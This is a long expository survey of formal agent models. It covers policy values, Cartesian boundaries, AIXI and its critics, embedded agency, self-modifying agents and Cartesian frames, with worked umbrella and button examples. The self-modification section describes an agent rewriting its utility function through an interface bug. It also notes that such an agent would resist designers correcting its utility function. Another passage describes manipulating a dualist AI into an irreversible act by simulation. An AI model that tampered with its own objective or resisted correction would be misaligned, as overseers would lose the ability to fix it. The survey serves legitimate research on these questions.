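# Policies, Cartesian boundaries and counterfactual policies in formal models of agents

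## Histories, policies and the value of a policy

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that takes in information and acts on it, such as a chess program, a thermostat, a shopper or a firm. Decision theorists, game theorists and artificial intelligence researchers use such models, and most of the models have the same three parts. The first is a policy, which maps what has happened so far to an action. The second is a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, crossed only by observations going in and actions coming out. It is usually called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct. The third is a way to say how much utility there would be if a different policy were inside the same boundary.

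Claiming that an agent chose well means comparing its policy with others it might have had. Claims about an agent's goals or intelligence often depend on the same comparison. But a policy the agent does not have produces no results to measure, so whoever makes the comparison has to decide what the world would have been like with it.

### Taking turns

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a way to measure the intelligence of arbitrary machines, describes an agent and an environment that send each other symbols. The agent sends actions from one finite set, and the environment, which goes first, sends observations from another. The history is the sequence of everything sent so far: o₁, then o₁a₁, then o₁a₁o₂, and so on. The environment also sends a number with each observation, called the reward, which is included in the history.

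A deterministic policy, written π, is a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns an action. A stochastic policy returns probabilities instead, so π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. The environment, written μ, takes a history ending in an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give nearly identical definitions and note that they are symmetric, since exchanging the set of actions for the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. These functions therefore don't determine which side has goals, and the modeller has to add that assumption.

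Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a guessing game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the policy "always guess one" wins half the time, compared with a quarter for either other guess, and no policy does better. If the coins might be biased, a player can gain by counting past heads and adjusting the guess to match. That player's behaviour changes over the game, but it follows a single policy throughout, a function that includes the learning. Replacing a policy therefore means replacing the whole function, including how the agent would have learned.

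### What a policy is worth

A utility function, written u, assigns a number to each complete history. Authors differ on where the number comes from. Legg and Hutter add up the rewards, with the total capped at 1 so that it stays finite however long the interaction lasts. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, attach utility to the sequence of states that the environment passes through, and regard it as external to the agent, a statement of the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. Either way, the value of a policy is an expected utility. For an interaction of n steps it is

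$$V(\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,u(h)$$

$$P(h\mid\pi,\mu)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\mu(o_t\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}\,o_t)$$

where h₍<t₎ stands for the part of the history before step t. In words: take every complete history that could occur, multiply its utility by the probability that it occurs when this policy meets this environment, and add up the results. The probability of a history is itself a product. It is the chance of the first observation, times the chance that the policy picks the first action after seeing it, times the chance of the second observation given all that, and so on to the end. The policy enters only through the factors marked π. Swap in another policy and those factors change, while μ and u stay as they were.

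In a one-step example, someone looks out of the window, sees rain or sun, and then takes an umbrella or leaves it. The probability of rain is 0.3. In the rain, utility is 6 with the umbrella and 0 without it. In the sun, the umbrella is a nuisance, so utility is 7 with it and 10 without it. There are two histories, "rain" and "sun", with two possible actions at each, so there are four deterministic policies.

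| Policy | Utility in rain | Utility in sun | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 6 | 7 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 |
| Never carry | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Carry only in rain | 6 | 10 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8 |
| Carry only in sun | 0 | 7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 |

The best and the worst policy both depend on the weather, so a policy that responds to an observation does not necessarily do well. A stochastic policy that tosses a fair coin whatever the weather is worth 6.85, which is also the average value of the four policies. On a rainy day, "always carry" and "carry only in rain" lead to the same action, but their values differ by 2.1 because of what each would have done in the sun.

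### Policies and the programs that compute them

A policy is a mathematical function, distinct from the machinery that produces the actions. Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent function, which maps sequences of percepts (their word for observations) to actions, from an agent program, which is code that runs on a particular machine. At each time step, the machine takes the program, the program's internal state and the newest percept, and returns an updated internal state and an action. The agent function that a program implements is the table listing the action the program produces after each possible sequence of percepts.

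Many programs can implement the same function. In the umbrella example, one program might contain only the rule "carry if it rains". Another might store the utilities, compare 6 with 0 when it rains and 7 with 10 when it is sunny, and pick the larger number. Both compute the same policy, which has a value of 8.8. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) uses a description partway between a table and code, in which one function updates the agent's memory and another picks an action from it.

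Some functions cannot be implemented by any program on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but its clock would run out long before then, so the function it implements is one that makes no move and loses on time. On a fast enough machine, the same code would implement a different function. The actual policy of a program G, written G*, is therefore defined only relative to a particular machine, which the notation leaves implicit.

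Russell and Subramanian define the value of a program as the value of the function it implements, which makes the two umbrella programs equally good in every environment. This is right as long as only actions cross the boundary. If somebody outside could read the code or had to pay for the electricity, one program might do better than the other, and the model as it stands could not represent the difference.

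### Counting policies

Even tiny problems have many policies. Suppose an agent has two actions, two possible observations and two steps, and observes before it acts at each step. At the first step there are 2 histories at which to act, one for each observation. At the second there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, since a history now consists of an observation, an action and another observation. A deterministic policy chooses one of two actions at each of the 10 histories, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. With a third step there are 42 histories and about 4.4 trillion policies. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis give the general formula in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), which covers teams of agents that each see only part of the situation, and they describe the growth as doubly exponential in the number of steps.

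Most of those policies duplicate the behaviour of others. Suppose a policy carries the umbrella when the first day is rainy. Then the two histories that begin "rain, no umbrella" can never occur under that policy, so what it prescribes for them doesn't affect its behaviour. The same holds for two of the histories that begin with sun. Only 6 of the 10 entries therefore affect behaviour. The other 4 can take any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the 1,024 policies reduce to 1,024 / 16 = 64 plans that differ in behaviour.

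Other conventions give different totals. Oliehoek and colleagues have the agent act once before it sees anything, which gives 5 histories, 32 policies and 8 distinct plans. Russell and Subramanian's functions take only percepts as input, not the agent's past actions, so the same two-step problem has 6 entries and 64 functions from the start. This form is more compact, and for a deterministic agent it loses no information about behaviour, because the agent can always work out what it must have done. However, it cannot record what the agent would do after an action it never takes.

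A stochastic policy that gives every action some probability can reach any history the environment allows, so Oliehoek and colleagues define stochastic policies over full histories of actions and observations. They distinguish these from mixed policies, which randomly pick one deterministic policy at the start and follow it for the whole interaction.

### The entries that a policy never uses

A strategy in game theory is a policy in the present sense, since it specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to move. Game theorists have therefore had to explain why they keep the idle entries. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) admits the redundancy and offers several justifications for it. The player might make a mistake in carrying out her plan and want to know what to do next. She might be writing instructions for somebody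 else, who could also make a mistake. Or the strategy might be another player's belief about what she would do, rather than her own plan.

One of the book's games shows how much can depend on that last reading. Player 1 chooses a or b. After a, Player 2's best reply gives Player 1 a payoff of 2. After b, Player 2 can end the game at once, with payoffs of 3 for Player 1 and 1 for herself, or pass the last move to Player 1, who then chooses g or h. Player 1 gets 1 from either, but Player 2 gets 2 from g and 0 from h.

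Suppose that Player 1's strategy is "a, and g if I move again". Because she plays a, she never gets to play g. If Player 2 expects g, she will pass the move back after b, so b would bring Player 1 only 1, and a is the better choice. If Player 2 expects h instead, she will end the game after b, so b would bring Player 1 3 and is the better choice. Player 1's best first move therefore depends on an entry in her strategy that she never uses. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, holds that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. He thinks that the conventional interpretation of a strategy does not match how game theorists apply the term, and that this mismatch causes much confusion.

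Two policies that differ only at idle entries have the same value V(π, μ). Every history that would call on an idle entry already contains an action that the policy takes with probability zero, so the product for that history is zero in the sum. Idle entries matter in the game because Player 2's strategy changed when Player 1's did. If Player 2's strategy is held fixed, she is an ordinary environment, and the difference between g and h does not affect her until Player 1 has played b and received the last move.

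An entry can go unused on a given occasion without being idle. On a rainy morning, the policy "carry only in rain" does not use its instruction for sun. But sun had a probability of 0.7, and that instruction contributed 7 of the 8.8 in the policy's value.

### Utility with another policy inside the boundary

The value V(π, μ) is defined only once the world has been divided into π and μ. A more general notation makes this division explicit by writing U(B, π) for the utility obtained when boundary B contains policy π. The notation comes from *PreDCA*, an informal account of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI system that would identify its user and help them. There, a program G has a boundary ⌈G⌉, U(⌈G⌉, G*) is the utility with the program's actual policy in place, and U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility if the same boundary instead contained a program implementing π. The policy π is a counterfactual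 policy, and replacing G* with it is policy substitution. If B is the line between the umbrella carrier and the weather, U(B, π) is the last column of the table.

The notation leaves two things open, and the first is where the boundary B lies. Suppose that Ann looks out of the window and always tells Ben the opposite of what she sees, and Ben then decides whether to carry the umbrella. If B encloses both of them, "carry when the observation is rain" is worth 8.8. If B encloses only Ben, the observation is what Ann tells him, and the same words describe a policy worth 4.9. Neither boundary is a mistake. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize their field for having no canonical formal model of an agent, and they list the boundary between agent and environment among the subjects that such a model could open up to study.

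The other question is what stays fixed when π is replaced. The chance of rain was 0.3 in every row of the table, which is reasonable because the weather does not depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. Player 2 is a harder case because her strategy depended on what she expected Player 1 to do. The notation U(B, π) does not specify whether her strategy should change when Player 1's policy does.

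There are five main views of what the boundary B is. The simplest is that the modeller stipulates it and nothing outside can alter the policy inside, as in AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent. A second is that the boundary is a choice of description and one world admits many of them, as in the formalism of Cartesian frames. A third is that it is a statistical boundary, a layer of variables that, once known, makes what is inside independent of what is outside. A fourth is that it can be found by causal experiment, by changing the consequences of a system's actions and seeing whether the system then acts differently. The fifth is Kosoy's view that an agent is a program, so the boundary should be sought wherever in the physical world that program is running.

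## The view that the boundary is given

On the simplest view, the boundary between agent and world is part of the problem statement. The modeller lists the possible actions and observations and doesn't ask which physical objects belong to which side. The best-known model of this kind is Hutter's AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. The game cannot change how the player thinks, although the player may change tactics while playing.

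### How AIXI picks an action

AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It begins with every computable environment, meaning every one whose responses a computer program could calculate, and weights each by its simplicity. If the shortest program for an environment ν is K(ν) bits long, its weight is 2 to the power −K(ν), so each extra bit halves it. Adding up the weighted environments gives a single mixture:

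$$M(o_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(o_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

Here the agent moves first, m is the number of steps, and each observation oₜ includes a reward rₜ. At step t, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\,M(o_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

The sums run over what the environment might send back, and the maxima run over what the agent might do next. They alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action. The calculation works backwards, finding the best last action for every possible history, then using those results to find the best second-to-last action, and so on to the present.

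Suppose an agent gets two button presses. Each time it can choose a safe button, which always gives a reward of 0.4, or a risky one. The risky button is either generous, giving 1 at every press, or dead, giving nothing. If these are the only two environments, and the shortest program for the generous one is one bit longer, then the dead one has twice the weight, so the probabilities are 2/3 for dead and 1/3 for generous.

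With only one press left, the risky button is worth 1/3, less than the safe button's 0.4. With two presses left, an agent that starts with the safe button learns nothing, so it presses the safe button again and expects 0.8 in total. If it starts with the risky button and gets a reward of 1, it presses that button again for a total of 2. If it gets 0, it switches to the safe button and ends with 0.4. The expected total is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.93, which is more than 0.8, so AIXI's rule explores by pressing the risky button first.

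| Policy | Value if dead | Value if generous | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Always risky | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Risky first, then risky only if it paid | 0.4 | 2 | 0.93 |

Policy substitution is trivial in this setting, since one only has to hold the environment fixed, insert another π and recompute. Each row of the table is one such substitution. The environments at the top are the same for every row because an environment's response depends on the actions, not on the policy that produced them. AIXI's policy is the one with the highest value under M. Choosing step by step and searching over whole policies give the same result, except that a best policy may contain any action in its idle entries.

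### The case for dualism

The main argument for dualism is that it gives every policy a defined value in every environment, including policies that nobody has built. A theorist can use these values to say exactly what it means to choose well. An optimal policy is one with the highest value, and a policy's regret is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for the environment it is actually in. In the table, the exploring policy has a regret of 0.4 if the risky button is dead and zero if it is generous. A learning theorem can then give conditions under which average regret shrinks towards zero as the interaction goes on, even if the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in.

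Critics of dualism concede much of this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment, accept that under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments. They say they feel they really understand agents of this kind, and want to understand agents that are part of the world equally well. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a replacement for the whole dualist framework, but say they have not yet proved better regret bounds with it. One of their tests for the theory is whether it agrees with the dualist model when there really is a boundary.

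Orseau and Ring (2012), two other critics, show in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* what a theorist might lose by giving up the boundary. They consider environments that contain the agent's code. For any agent, one of these environments gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all such environments. Dualism rules these environments out, because a dualist environment must treat two agents alike as long as they act alike.

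The definitions don't guarantee that AIXI itself behaves sensibly. AIXI extends to agents a method called Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences by giving more weight to shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this choice matters little for Solomonoff induction, because changing the machine shifts the bounds for prediction only by a constant, but that nobody knows of a similar theorem for AIXI. The paper describes choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

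The button example shows how this can happen. If the generous environment takes two more bits than the dead one in another language, its probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Trying the risky button first is then worth 0.72, less than the 0.8 from playing safe, so the agent never finds out whether the environment is generous. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. These are serious problems for AIXI, but they come from the weights. Every policy still has a value in each environment, and the boundary is as clear as before.

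### An environment that is not a function

Demski and Garrabrant object to a more basic assumption, that the environment is a function of the agent's actions. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures, and he chooses by comparing the outputs that different inputs would produce. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no such function to optimise, and her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it would mean for that action to be better than the others.

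Their main illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what will happen. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect no such proof to exist. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", and suppose P is provable. A long enough search will find the proof, so the agent will take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.

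So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because it is logically correct but leaves the agent with $5 less than it could have had. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve the problem, since an agent certain that it won't take the $10 would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected utility of taking it.

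A common suggestion is to keep the agent slightly uncertain of its own action. Demski and Garrabrant answer that this can make the agent compare its actions wrongly. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be terrible because it would mean that the agent was broken, and that may be the only reason it goes left. Forcing the agent to take each action at random now and then works better, because an agent that plays similar games often enough can learn what its alternatives lead to. It can't learn this way when a decision comes up only once.

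The dualist's best reply is that AIXI doesn't need to be given the right function, because its mixture contains all the computable ones and AIXI gradually gives more weight to those that fit its observations. If someone rewires a robot so that the command "left" moves its right arm, the rewired robot is another environment that AIXI can learn. AIXI can likewise learn any other computable way the world might respond to its outputs. It also avoids the five-and-ten problem, because every environment in the mixture specifies what would follow each action, whether or not the agent takes it.

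This reply works well where the world responds only to the agent's outputs, but it is weaker where the world contains copies of the agent. Two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences will do the same thing, and Demski and Garrabrant note that whether a robot controls both actions or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Another problem is that Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about it. AIXI holds every complete hypothesis, but only because it is uncomputable, so it never appears in the computable worlds it considers. Researchers have tried to fix this within the theory of AIXI by giving the agent an oracle that lets it reason about machines like itself or, in Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, by having it predict its actions and observations together.

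### Finding the agent inside physics

Kosoy and Appel start from what a dualist agent would have to learn about a world like ours. The laws of physics don't refer to any particular observer, so even with a full description of the universe, perhaps as a quantum wavefunction, a robot couldn't tell what its camera will show next. It would also need what they call a bridge rule, which translates the physical state into the camera's pixel values and the robot's commands into physical events. A dualist hypothesis has to include this rule, which lengthens its shortest program and lowers its weight.

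The bridge rule may well be longer than the laws of physics. This would undermine the reason for weighting hypotheses by simplicity, which is that we expect the world to follow simple laws. A bridge rule for a random clump of dust in outer space is also about as long as one for the robot's computer, so the agent starts by giving the two about equal weight as candidates for what it is. It then needs a lot of data to rule out the dust.

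Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that the disadvantage is small. Solomonoff induction needs only about a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions to do as well as any predictor a thousand bits long, and a thousand bits is not much for a robot with a camera. They answer that each extra bit can slow practical algorithms far more. In one of their examples, an agent has to guess an n-digit password, is rewarded only for a correct guess, and may keep trying. A four-digit password takes up to 10,000 attempts and an eight-digit one up to 100 million, so doubling the length of what the agent has to learn squares the maximum number of attempts. They also note that even Solomonoff induction can be slow to choose among the few hypotheses that survive the early data, and that a rare mistake can be important.

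In their example of the covered camera, "all the pixels go black" is a very short description in the language of observations but a long one in the language of physics, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in the laws. A dualist can therefore take an accurate hypothesis and append "but once all the pixels go black, everything works differently", adding only a few bits to its length. If the addition takes 10 bits, the altered hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the original, and nothing the agent sees before the camera goes dark counts against it. As Kosoy and Appel put it, "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics," but the altered hypothesis leaves the agent seriously unsure what will happen if somebody covers the lens.

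A dualist can answer that covering the camera once rules out the altered hypothesis, because it makes a wrong prediction. But the agent may have to decide before it has had that experience, and many other events are just as easy to describe in terms of pixels.

The last of these complaints is about origins. The theory of evolution explains why we exist, which we count as evidence for it, and we use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. In a dualist model, the agent exists from the start under every hypothesis, so its existence has probability 1 on all of them and can't favour one over another. A dualist could still learn about resistance by watching bacteria, but it couldn't use its own existence as evidence for evolution, though people find that evidence convincing.

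Kosoy and Appel also argue that bridge rules leave a dualist open to manipulation. Suppose an agent in a hypothetical universe runs simulations of a powerful dualist AI's surroundings, designed so that the AI's observations are unusually easy to locate. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" then has a shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis, and the AI may come to believe it. The simulator can choose a moment at which the simulation departs from reality, and so induce the AI to do something irreversible that the simulator wants. The manipulation would require the AI to predict the simulator's motives in some detail, and the argument is informal.

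The most general defence of AIXI is that its prior is universal. For any computable probability distribution, AIXI's mixture assigns each sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution assigns it. This includes the distribution a non-dualist agent would use for the same observations, so AIXI should eventually catch up with that agent. Kosoy and Appel reply that the non-dualist agent's probabilities depend on its own source code, because its theory requires working out where in the world that code is running. AIXI has no source code. For a dualist agent with source code, they argue that high intelligence requires a long program, which makes the non-dualist hypothesis long too, so the agent would need a great deal of data to reach it. They admit that, conversely, an intelligent agent of the kind they propose would give dualism a low prior probability.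 The disagreement is therefore partly about which assumption to start from, and a dualist agent with enough data loses less than the examples suggest.

### Actions that change the policy

So far the agent's policy has stayed fixed, but this is not guaranteed for a physical machine. A robot could edit its own code or drop something heavy on its computer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this possibility by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world in the usual way, and the other specifies the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that wants to stay as it is specifies its current policy every time.

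Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, since a single policy already includes it. When a policy has to choose among policies, the model has it choose a name, such as a string of program code, because there are always more policies than options for a policy to choose from. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent can never switch to them.

In a second version of the model the action selects the agent's next utility function, and the agent's later behaviour follows from that. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it calculates value, and they distinguish three ways:

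- A hedonistic value function scores each future step with the utility function that the agent will have by then.
- An ignorant value function uses the current utility function, and assumes that the current policy will go on choosing the actions.
- A realistic value function also uses the current utility function, but takes into account that the modified policy will choose the later actions.

Suppose that the agent has two games to play, and that its original utility function gives 1 for each win. It wins 80 per cent of the time if it plays carefully and 10 per cent if it plays carelessly. During the first game it can type the command. From then on every result has a utility of 1, so it has no reason to try. It plays the first game carefully whether or not it types the command, but if it does, it plays the second carelessly.

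| Value function | Keep the utility function | Change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function as it is, and only its figures match the number of games it would actually win. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. They say that agents built on a dualist view of the world, in which actions can never affect the agent, are typically ignorant.

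A dualist might reply that AIXI can represent the damage as a change in its environment. On this hypothesis, AIXI's policy still chooses careful moves after the command, but the environment ignores them and plays careless ones. Such an environment is computable, and under this hypothesis the change is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, the same as for the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues exclude this hypothesis by assuming that the agent does not expect its observations to depend on its self-modifications. Even without that assumption, the reply works only if AIXI already gives the hypothesis enough weight. Its past cannot provide direct evidence of what happens after a change it has never made, and the first such change may be permanent.

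The theorem about realistic agents strengthens an earlier result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an optimal agent will not modify itself if it makes changes only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition and show that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy the agent switches to will also act optimally, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Their theorem covers only the histories that actually occur, so the new policy may contain bad instructions for other histories. It also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself and whose effects it understands. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the theorem fails for agents that are not perfectly rational.

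A realistic agent is also not necessarily safe. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function, for the same reason that it declines to change the function on its own. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

When an agent can modify itself, substituting a different policy means changing the policy it starts with. In this model, the initial policy chooses only the first action. That action names the policy that chooses the second action, and so on. Everything after the start follows from the initial policy and what the environment does. The utility of a different starting policy is therefore still well defined, and the boundary still exists because only the agent can change what is inside it.

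### The agent as bits in the environment's memory

Orseau and Ring remove that protection in stages. They begin with an agent entirely outside the environment, as in AIXI and the measure of intelligence that Legg derived from it. Such an agent can use unlimited computation, and they point out that a real machine built this way would compute forever and never act.

They then limit the agent's resources, much as Russell and Subramanian did when they asked for the best program on a given machine. The agent gets a fixed number of computation steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. If the agent runs out of time, the model outputs a default action. At each interaction, the agent chooses an action and its own next policy, subject to the same limits. Up to this point, the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's code.

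In the next stage, which Orseau and Ring call the space-embedded agent, it can do both. The agent proposes its next policy to the environment, which returns the policy the agent will really have. This may be quite different from the one proposed. They had tried an earlier form of the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where the agent is mortal because the environment can rewrite its program. Separate channels for actions and observations are now unnecessary, because the environment can write any message directly into the agent's memory. The agent keeps one privilege, since an unlimited computer outside the world still runs its code.

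The last stage takes that away as well. The environment now computes the agent, with whatever time and memory it happens to provide. Orseau and Ring define the best agent of this kind, which they call space-time-embedded, as follows:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\ell}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here πₜ is the string of bits in the agent's part of memory at step t, ρ is the environment, u is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight that step t receives. There is no separate term for the agent's choices. ρ gives the probability of every change to the bits, including changes we would ordinarily describe as the agent thinking or acting. The maximisation is only over π₁, the initial string, which may be at most ℓ bits long.

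Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and the designer chooses its initial pattern. Utility is 1 as long as some critical part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial pattern preserves the heart longest on average. If the patch is large enough, this may require a pattern that learns about the gliders and avoids them.

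Policy substitution is still possible here, by putting different cells in the square, running the same rules, and counting how long the heart survives. But the boundary exists only at the first moment. Orseau and Ring observe that once the interaction begins, the line between agent and environment may quickly blur or vanish. The heart may drift away from the original square. From then on, πₜ may be only the part of the world that the utility function takes as input, and the designer could widen it to the whole grid. The cells put in the square are also a program rather than a policy, and two programs for the same policy can have different values, because one may be slower or easier for a glider to break.

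The definition avoids Emmy's problem of how an agent should reason about its own choice, since Orseau and Ring calculate the value of each initial string from outside and pick the highest. The calculation determines whether the winning agent reasons about itself. In their account, whatever sets the initial program, such as a team of programmers, makes the genuine choice. That puts the programmers in Alexei's position, comparing inputs to a function. But the programmers are also part of the environment, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, so what it means for them to choose still needs explaining.

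Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded in the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. One might agree after considering the Game of Life, where a motionless wall that absorbs gliders would be the optimal agent if it protected the heart better than anything that learns. The equation does not require the optimal pattern to observe anything or to have more than one way of behaving. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework may be a step backwards for narrow applications, since it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

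## The view that the boundary is a choice

In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, the boundary is a line around some cells, and it may blur as soon as the cells start to change. Another way to model an agent that is part of the world is to treat the boundary as part of how someone describes the world. Two people can then draw different boundaries in the same world without either being wrong. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) formalizes this idea.

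A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of possible agents, a set E of possible environments, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world. A possible agent is a way the agent could be, such as an action it might take or a policy it might follow. Garrabrant writes a · e for the world that results from agent a and environment e. He draws the frame as a matrix, with a row for each possible agent, a column for each possible environment, and the resulting world in each cell.

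If the rows are policies, substituting a policy means moving to another row in the same column. In the notation U(B, π), the frame corresponds to B and the row to π. A utility function assigns a number to each cell. An expected utility also needs a probability for each column, which the theory does not yet include. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a presentation for philosophers, leaves these probabilities to later work.

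A dualist model builds policies out of given actions and observations. Garrabrant starts instead with the matrix, which has no labels for actions or observations, and works out from its pattern what the agent can observe and what it can control.

### Observing the rain

The umbrella example gives two frames. If the agent has to decide without seeing the weather, its frame has only the first two rows below. If the agent can look out of the window first, its frame has all four.

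| Possible agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds, such as all those in which it rains. Garrabrant calls an event S observable if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that acts like a₀ inside the event and like a₁ outside it. In every column e, that row has to satisfy

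$$a\cdot e\in S\;\Rightarrow\;a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\cdot e\notin S\;\Rightarrow\;a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e$$

In the two-row frame, let a₀ be "always carry" and a₁ be "never carry". The definition requires a row with an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun. Neither row fits, so rain is not observable. In the four-row frame, for any choice of a₀ and a₁, the required row must match a₀ in the rain and a₁ in the sun. Each of the four possible combinations has its own row, so rain is observable.

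In this sense, an agent can observe something if it can choose differently depending on whether that thing is true. Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, notes that the test is all or nothing. If the agent had the option "carry only in rain" but not "carry only in sun", rain would not be observable, even though the agent could respond to it.

The definition also has odd results for agents with few options. An agent that can only leave its umbrella at home has a single row, so a₀ and a₁ are always the same and the agent passes the test for every event, including rain. If it gains the option of always carrying an umbrella, it no longer counts as observing the rain. Garrabrant accepts in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that such results may seem counter-intuitive, but replies that in a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent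 can condition its choices on.

### Control, and the meteor

An agent can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside it. If the agent can do both, the event is controllable. Both umbrella agents control whether they carry an umbrella. The one that sees the weather also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, since "carry only in rain" guarantees a match and "carry only in sun" guarantees a mismatch.

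The matrix gives no reason to treat carrying the umbrella as the agent's real output and the match as only a consequence, rather than the reverse. Similarly, a speaker can control both the movements of her mouth and the words she says, and the theory does not require us to decide which of them are her actions.

No event is both controllable and observable if there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent could both observe and control whether it was carrying an umbrella. It would need a row for the policy "if I am carrying an umbrella, act like 'never carry', and otherwise act like 'always carry'". No such row is possible, because the agent would have to leave the umbrella behind if it was carrying it, and carry it if it wasn't.

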